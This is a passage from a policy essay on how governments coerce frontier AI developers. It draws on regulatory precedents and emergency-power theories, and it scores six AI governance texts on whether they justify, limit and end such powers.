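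- in eight, it did better than the alternatives;
- in six, it did worse;
- in ten, the result depended on how officials applied it, was tangled up with other reforms, or showed no difference.

Half of the favourable results were reported without numbers, and many of the studies covered fewer than five years. The review therefore gives little reason to think that a pyramid works better on average.

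It does identify common ways to fail. Officials may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. Companies often see inspectors as harsher than the inspectors mean to be. Van der Heijden cites Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, on the danger of a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which harsh treatment makes sceptical companies more sceptical. After an accident, politicians may blame the regulator for its soft approach and push it to become severe suddenly, which destroys trust.

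### Food recalls and a reactor in Ohio

Since 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a graded power to remove dangerous food from sale. It must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution at once, and must offer a hearing within two days. It can order a recall only after these steps.

The FDA very rarely reaches the last step, ordering a recall. The health department's inspector general counted 1,557 food recalls between October 2012 and May 2015, and the FDA had ordered none of them. The agency issued its first recall order in April 2018, against a company that refused to recall herbal products contaminated with salmonella.

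This is good evidence that officials can hold a severe power for years without using it routinely. It is weaker evidence that the power makes companies cooperate, because they recalled food voluntarily before 2011, when lawsuits and bad publicity already gave them strong reasons to. A food company can also recall one batch and keep selling the rest, while a developer may have only one leading model.

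Nuclear power shows the opposite danger, that regulators may not use the powers they have. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by 31 December so that engineers could look for cracks. The owner wanted more time, and the commission agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission already had evidence of a possible problem when it compromised with the owner, which would have lost money from an earlier shutdown.

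### A few firms in a fast-moving field

Some of this evidence applies well to frontier AI. Van der Heijden found that responsive regulation should work better when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the company cares about the long term. Both conditions hold for the leading developers, which expect to release models for years.

The small number of developers also causes problems. An air-pollution regulator can learn from thousands of plants, most of which eventually break a rule in a measurable way. An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies and a few serious incidents to learn from, so it could not easily tell whether a warning had worked or the company had been lucky. Any difference in how it treats those companies can also look like favouritism, and sometimes it will be favouritism.

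A threat to shut down a developer is less credible if the government depends on its products. This was part of the difficulty at Davis-Besse, where stopping the reactor was certain to cause large losses and the accident it would prevent might never have happened. Officials could make the threat more credible by having a less disruptive measure available, such as disabling one ability for ten days.

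Graduated steps may also be too slow. A regulator that spends three months on each step from warning to suspension would need most of a year, and by then the developer may have moved on to another model. The steps would have to take days, or carry over from one of the company's models to the next.

### Three plans for emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about how to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that each renewal should need a larger majority than the last. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for two more, and 80% every two months after that. In the House of Representatives, 80% is 348 votes, so from about the seventh month 88 members could end the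 emergency by voting against renewal. Currently, 146 members can keep an emergency going even if all the others vote to end it.

The Brennan Center has proposed a milder version, in which a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and each renewal would also need Congress's approval. Congress often fails to act, so it is important that under either plan an emergency would end without a vote.

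Ackerman's plan would probably have forced Congress to pass a permanent export law long before 2018. But it could let a small minority release a model that was still dangerous. A vote on a single company's model would also encourage members to reward or punish that company. Congress would do better to vote on whether the emergency power should continue, and leave orders against particular companies to judges.

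Oren Gross, an Israeli legal scholar, argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that the law should not stretch to fit emergencies. He proposed that an official who thinks a disaster requires breaking the law should do so openly, explain why, and let the public decide whether to forgive or punish him. The law then stays strict for everyone else. Early American practice was similar. Casey and colleagues describe how presidents sometimes acted without authority, risking impeachment and personal lawsuits, and Congress later approved their actions or paid their damages. Thomas Jefferson wrote that such an officer must "risk himself on the justice of the controlling powers of the constitution".

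Under Gross's plan, officials who ordered a mistaken shutdown would risk punishment, but that risk has fallen. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. The plan also works poorly when officials need someone else to act. The government cannot easily switch off a hosted model itself, and a company that receives an openly illegal order may refuse it.

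Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive during emergencies because it has better information and can act faster. They also rejected the idea of a ratchet, in which every emergency permanently reduces freedom. If that were true, they reasoned, two centuries of wars would have left Americans with far less freedom than they have, but governments have given up many wartime powers.

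The record of the 1977 law partly supports them, since 31 of the 77 emergencies declared under it had ended by September 2025 and the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs. But the record also shows why their answer is incomplete, because a society can become freer overall while one power keeps growing, and a company subject to that power gains little from greater freedom elsewhere.

Their argument about information is weaker for AI than for war. A developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, although intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to misuse it. Judges would therefore have less reason to defer to officials on what a model can do than on which foreign hackers are using it.

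Posner and Vermeule also expect elections and public opinion to restrain the executive where courts do not. That could work for a popular hosted model, because millions of users would notice a shutdown and many would complain. It would do little to protect a company that officials ordered to stop an internal research project, since few voters would know the project existed.

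## How well does writing on AI governance assess coercion?

Ackerman's plan for emergency powers specifies who must vote to extend an emergency, how often, and by what majority. Writers on AI governance seldom go into such detail about how a power should end. They do better at explaining why a government might need the power and whether a milder one would work. Six questions bring out the difference:

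1. Do the authors say whom the state would coerce, and which right that would burden?
2. Do they justify each step separately?
3. Do they compare it with a milder step?
4. Do they say what evidence is enough?
5. Do they say how the state gives the power back?
6. Do they name anything the state may never do?

The table applies these questions to six texts. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing frontier models. Curl and Rozenshtein mapped the points where governments can intervene, from chip makers to users. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI companies instead of particular models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should build expertise now and put off most regulation. Leicht's *Locked Down* predicts that the American security agencies will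 gradually take control of frontier AI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law.

| | Whom, and which right? | Each step justified? | Milder step? | Enough evidence? | Given back? | Never allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anderljung and colleagues** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
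| **Ball and Ramakrishnan** | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| **Curl and Rozenshtein** | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Winter and Bullock** | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| **Leicht** | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| **ARI** | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

"Yes" means the authors give a clear answer for most of the powers they discuss. "Partly" means they give an answer for only some of those powers, or only in general terms. Curl and Rozenshtein's row covers their design principles and their discussion of chips, cloud computing, data and model developers.

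The first three questions produced five clear answers and two noes, while the last three produced no clear answers and 12 noes. These authors therefore help a legislator more with choosing a power than with deciding when officials may use it and what limits must apply.

Six chosen texts can't show how common this pattern is. Two of them have authors at the same organisation, the Institute for Law & AI, so they are not fully independent. Another reader could reasonably move several answers between "partly" and "no". A short list of conditions also has less room for detail than a long research paper.

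The sample also lacks both ends of the debate, since no civil-liberties group or advocate of a pause in AI development wrote any of the six. Such writers might do better on some questions. For example, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's brief for Anthropic names the burdened right directly. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed would restrict training but preserve access to today's safe applications, so it at least exempts something from the restriction.

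### The early case for a licence

Calls to license frontier AI were already common in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing regime and thought that models above a certain size and ability should not be freely shared around the world. They also cited two American polls on creating a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Support was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in a later poll.

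"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by 24 authors, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that experts and officials develop safety standards, that developers register and report to the government, and that the state make developers comply. It considered three options for compliance, in increasing order of severity: developers could certify themselves voluntarily, an authority could name and fine those that broke the standards, or the government could require a licence.

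The case for a licence was that fines come only after a developer has broken the rules. A licence for development was also considered, because models can be stolen or used internally before release. It was compared to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. Another precedent was the federal programme for dangerous pathogens, under which most people who hold them must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

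Anderljung and colleagues would have required a licence only for "the highest-risk AI activities", where the evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other approaches "appear inadequate". They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. This comes close to the necessity condition in the proportionality test, and it is why the paper is clear about separate steps and milder measures. The word "appear" weakens the requirement, because an official could meet it by predicting that fines would fail, without ever having imposed one.

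They also wanted governments to hire experts and improve safety tests before enforcing rules strictly. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) urged serious consideration of a system for approving frontier models, but it likewise asked governments to pursue several other measures first. Expert staff and good tests make honest mistakes less likely, but they don't protect a developer from an official who blocks its model despite knowing it is safe.

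Anderljung and colleagues warned that "narrow political interests" and authoritarian governments could abuse the power to constrain frontier AI. They asked who should hold that power, which checks it needed and how little of it would be enough, but left these questions for later work. That was reasonable in 2023, when no American official held such a power, but anyone who cites their paper today to support licensing still has to answer those questions.

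### Whose freedom is at stake?

All six texts identify developers as a target of regulation, but most describe the burden on them as a harm to innovation that a large enough benefit can outweigh, not as a limit on a right.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. They argue that many dangers arise from what a company does as a whole. A developer might let spies steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only in combination. A law about individual models could fail to cover any of these dangers.

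The rules could range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants, with constant inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan say some form of disclosure seems warranted but take no position on the rest. They mention "serious risks to personal liberty" only when discussing limits on who may use or possess powerful models.

Supervising companies instead of models makes rights a more pressing concern, because inspectors could examine a company's employees, research and internal decisions as well as its models. A researcher who failed a security clearance could lose her job without having done anything wrong. The approach would also cover only a few firms, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten at the American frontier. A published spending threshold at least stops officials from choosing which of those firms to cover.

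Curl and Rozenshtein give the fullest account of who bears the burden. They point out that rules on collecting data or disclosing how a model works can raise free-speech claims, and that monitoring cloud customers could expose trade secrets. They compare a cloud provider's power to cut off a developer to a bank's power to freeze an account, because both take effect immediately. Officials could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

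Some papers on AI governance also consider the people whom regulation would protect. Rules that apply before any harm occurs cost developers money, which they usually recover from customers. If the state waits until something goes wrong, the victims suffer first and must then seek compensation in court, which is hardest for people who can't afford lawyers. An assessment of coercion that counted only the burden on developers would leave out these victims.

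### Would something milder work?

Winter and Bullock recommend only mild measures: reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protections, better government hiring and stronger security for model weights. These can impose very little burden. For example, a proposed federal reporting rule, later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months.

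They think governments should spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the arrival of a technology as important as the industrial revolution would justify a measure's cost. They exclude measures that would significantly slow innovation, so their argument supports public spending much more than it supports restrictions on developers.

They consider the objection that a government that has a power will start to see reasons to use it. They reply that the measures they recommend "aren't weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". This is true of a report on its own, but officials who already have export controls could use the report to choose a target, much as police could use a gun register.

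Winter and Bullock also argue that a well-informed government can respond less heavily in an emergency, so better information may prevent a severe order.

Where possible, Curl and Rozenshtein favour strengthening potential victims over restricting developers, an approach they call "armor the sheep". If a hospital uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software, an attacker's model becomes less dangerous without the state issuing an order against anyone. They accept that this will not always work, because some threats, such as nuclear weapons, have no adequate defence.

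### What would be enough evidence?

The most detailed answer is also the oldest. Anderljung and colleagues sorted models into four groups after a risk assessment:

- **No severe risk:** no extra restrictions on release.
- **No severe risk found, but much uncertainty:** limits on who may receive the weights, and close monitoring.
- **Some severe risks, but also safe uses:** safeguards such as checking users' identities or banning certain applications.
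- **Severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce:** no release, and perhaps deletion of the model.

The paper also takes the incremental-risk approach that Maldonado later recommended, judging a model's abilities against what people could do without it. The main gap is at the top of the scale. A model belongs there if its developer cannot reduce the risks "with sufficiently high confidence", but the paper gives no figure or test for how much confidence is sufficient. It also does not discuss whether the state could order deletion, the most drastic measure in any of the six texts.

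Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good reason for not tying their rules to evidence of danger. If a law covered a company only after it had found a dangerous ability in its models, the company would have a reason not to look. This strongly supports using some other measure, such as spending, to decide which companies a law covers. It is a much weaker argument against requiring evidence before a suspension, because the law can make every covered company test its models regularly, whatever the company expects to find.

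Winter and Bullock want governments to act "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed". In June the danger seemed clear to the officials who issued the export order, but not to Anthropic. A legislator would still need to decide who has to be convinced and what evidence is enough.

ARI would allow the government to restrict a model in the most serious cases, if the developer "violates clear standards" or the model "poses substantial risks to public safety". A developer can check whether it has violated a clear standard. The second condition would let officials act against a developer that had followed every rule, and "substantial" could describe the risks of many models that hospitals and banks use every day.

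ARI asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict, or pause" deployment, which would rule out a letter like the one Anthropic received. But it applies the same condition to all three measures, although a ban is far more serious than a pause. ARI calls its conditions a starting point and promised a detailed proposal, so they indicate its priorities but may not include everything it would require.

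### Giving powers back and ruling things out

Leicht gives the clearest account of how a power over AI could become permanent. Officials respond to each threat, such as theft or misuse, with a restriction that goes too far. Critics force them to soften it, but some of it remains. Developers who fear worse restrictions begin to ask permission before every release. If the National Security Agency sees each model before release, it can hold one up by taking longer over its tests, without having to forbid it.

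Leicht also argues that control over AI could last longer than control over earlier technologies, because a government could use the most advanced models to monitor chips and rival developers. That would make it especially important to decide in advance how the state gives power back. Leicht instead proposes ways to divide power. Civilian agencies would keep a role alongside the intelligence services, independent evaluators would test models, and Congress would legislate soon, before a crisis pushed it into giving the executive more power.

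Dividing power has a practical advantage over a written prohibition, which does little if nobody has the means to discover a breach or the authority to respond. Leicht likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but cannot regulate. Such a body could reveal that officials had exaggerated a danger. But if every institution shared the same fear, dividing power among them would do little to protect a developer.

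Anderljung and colleagues offer a partial way out of restrictions. If a model's risks are uncertain, officials could monitor it for a period such as 12 months, then treat it as posing no severe risk if no clear evidence of danger has appeared. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that regulators might keep widening their definition of a dangerous ability, and suggest that legislatures list the factors regulators must consider, though neither proposal would end the licensing power.

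ARI proposes nearly the opposite of an expiry date. It would let the government gradually hand the job of checking developers to approved private firms, but insists that the government "must always retain the authority to act" if they fail. This rule, one of the firmest in its list, protects the state's power. ARI also wants penalties to be free from "political whims", which could become a ban on punishing critics. But ARI begins that sentence by insisting that compliance cannot be optional, so it may be at least as worried about officials who let a favoured company off.

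Winter and Bullock take the abuse of government powers more seriously than most writers on AI governance. They left broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because governments could use them to entrench themselves or punish opponents, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. They also recognize that such measures are hard to forbid, since a government might need to cut a company out of military supply chains quickly in a real emergency. But officials already had export controls, and used them against Anthropic less than two months after the essay appeared.

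The closest they come to a fixed limit is suggesting a law that would prohibit officials from using AI systems that are too willing to carry out illegal orders. This would make some abuses harder, but Lutnick could still have sent his letter. For other abuses, they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. The White House is a poor safeguard when the president leads the attack on a company, as he did in February.

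### Can authors leave rights to the courts?

The authors could reply that a policy paper sets out options and that judges decide whether an option violates someone's rights. Curl and Rozenshtein say they advocate no specific policies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss only whom a law should cover. It would be unfair to criticise either pair for failing to justify a shutdown power they never proposed.

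Other writers can also supply the legal analysis. Mark and Scher did this for two of the more restrictive powers under debate, licensing frontier models and classifying AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both think developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe. Yet the First Amendment test they apply to bans on publishing research requires stronger evidence than any of the six texts in the table does, so the division of labour between policy writers and lawyers can work well.

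Judging coercion by legal risk works less well when courts have little power to intervene. Mark and Scher advise policymakers to choose "policies that courts will uphold and that run a low risk of litigation". An export order does well by that standard because Congress has exempted such orders from most judicial review. But a company's poor chance of winning in court doesn't show that an order was justified. Mark and Scher would not approve of every order that survives a court challenge, but their method doesn't assess whether a milder order would have been enough.

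Judges also depend on other people for many of the answers. A court can ask whether a filter would have worked as well as a suspension, but engineers and policy specialists are better placed to judge that and to estimate how long a developer needs to repair a flaw. That estimate should determine how long an emergency order lasts. If the specialists leave these questions to judges, the judges may have to rely on the official who issued the order.

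A better reply is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Winter and Bullock point out that California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should be able to update the definition of a frontier model. But Congress can let an agency change which models a law covers while fixing what officials may do to their developers. It can forbid officials from punishing a critic, for example, without predicting the next model's abilities.

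The six questions could be answered briefly. ARI could have written its condition on restricting models to let an agency suspend a model for up to ten days, despite the burden on the developer's business and its customers, if independent tests show that the model gives attackers much more help than other available tools and no filter can block that help in time. A longer suspension would need new evidence and a judge's approval. The agency would have to lift the suspension once a filter worked, and no official could order one to punish the developer for criticising the government. Lawmakers might prefer a limit of five or thirty days, but if the statute set no limit, a court would have little basis for choosing one.
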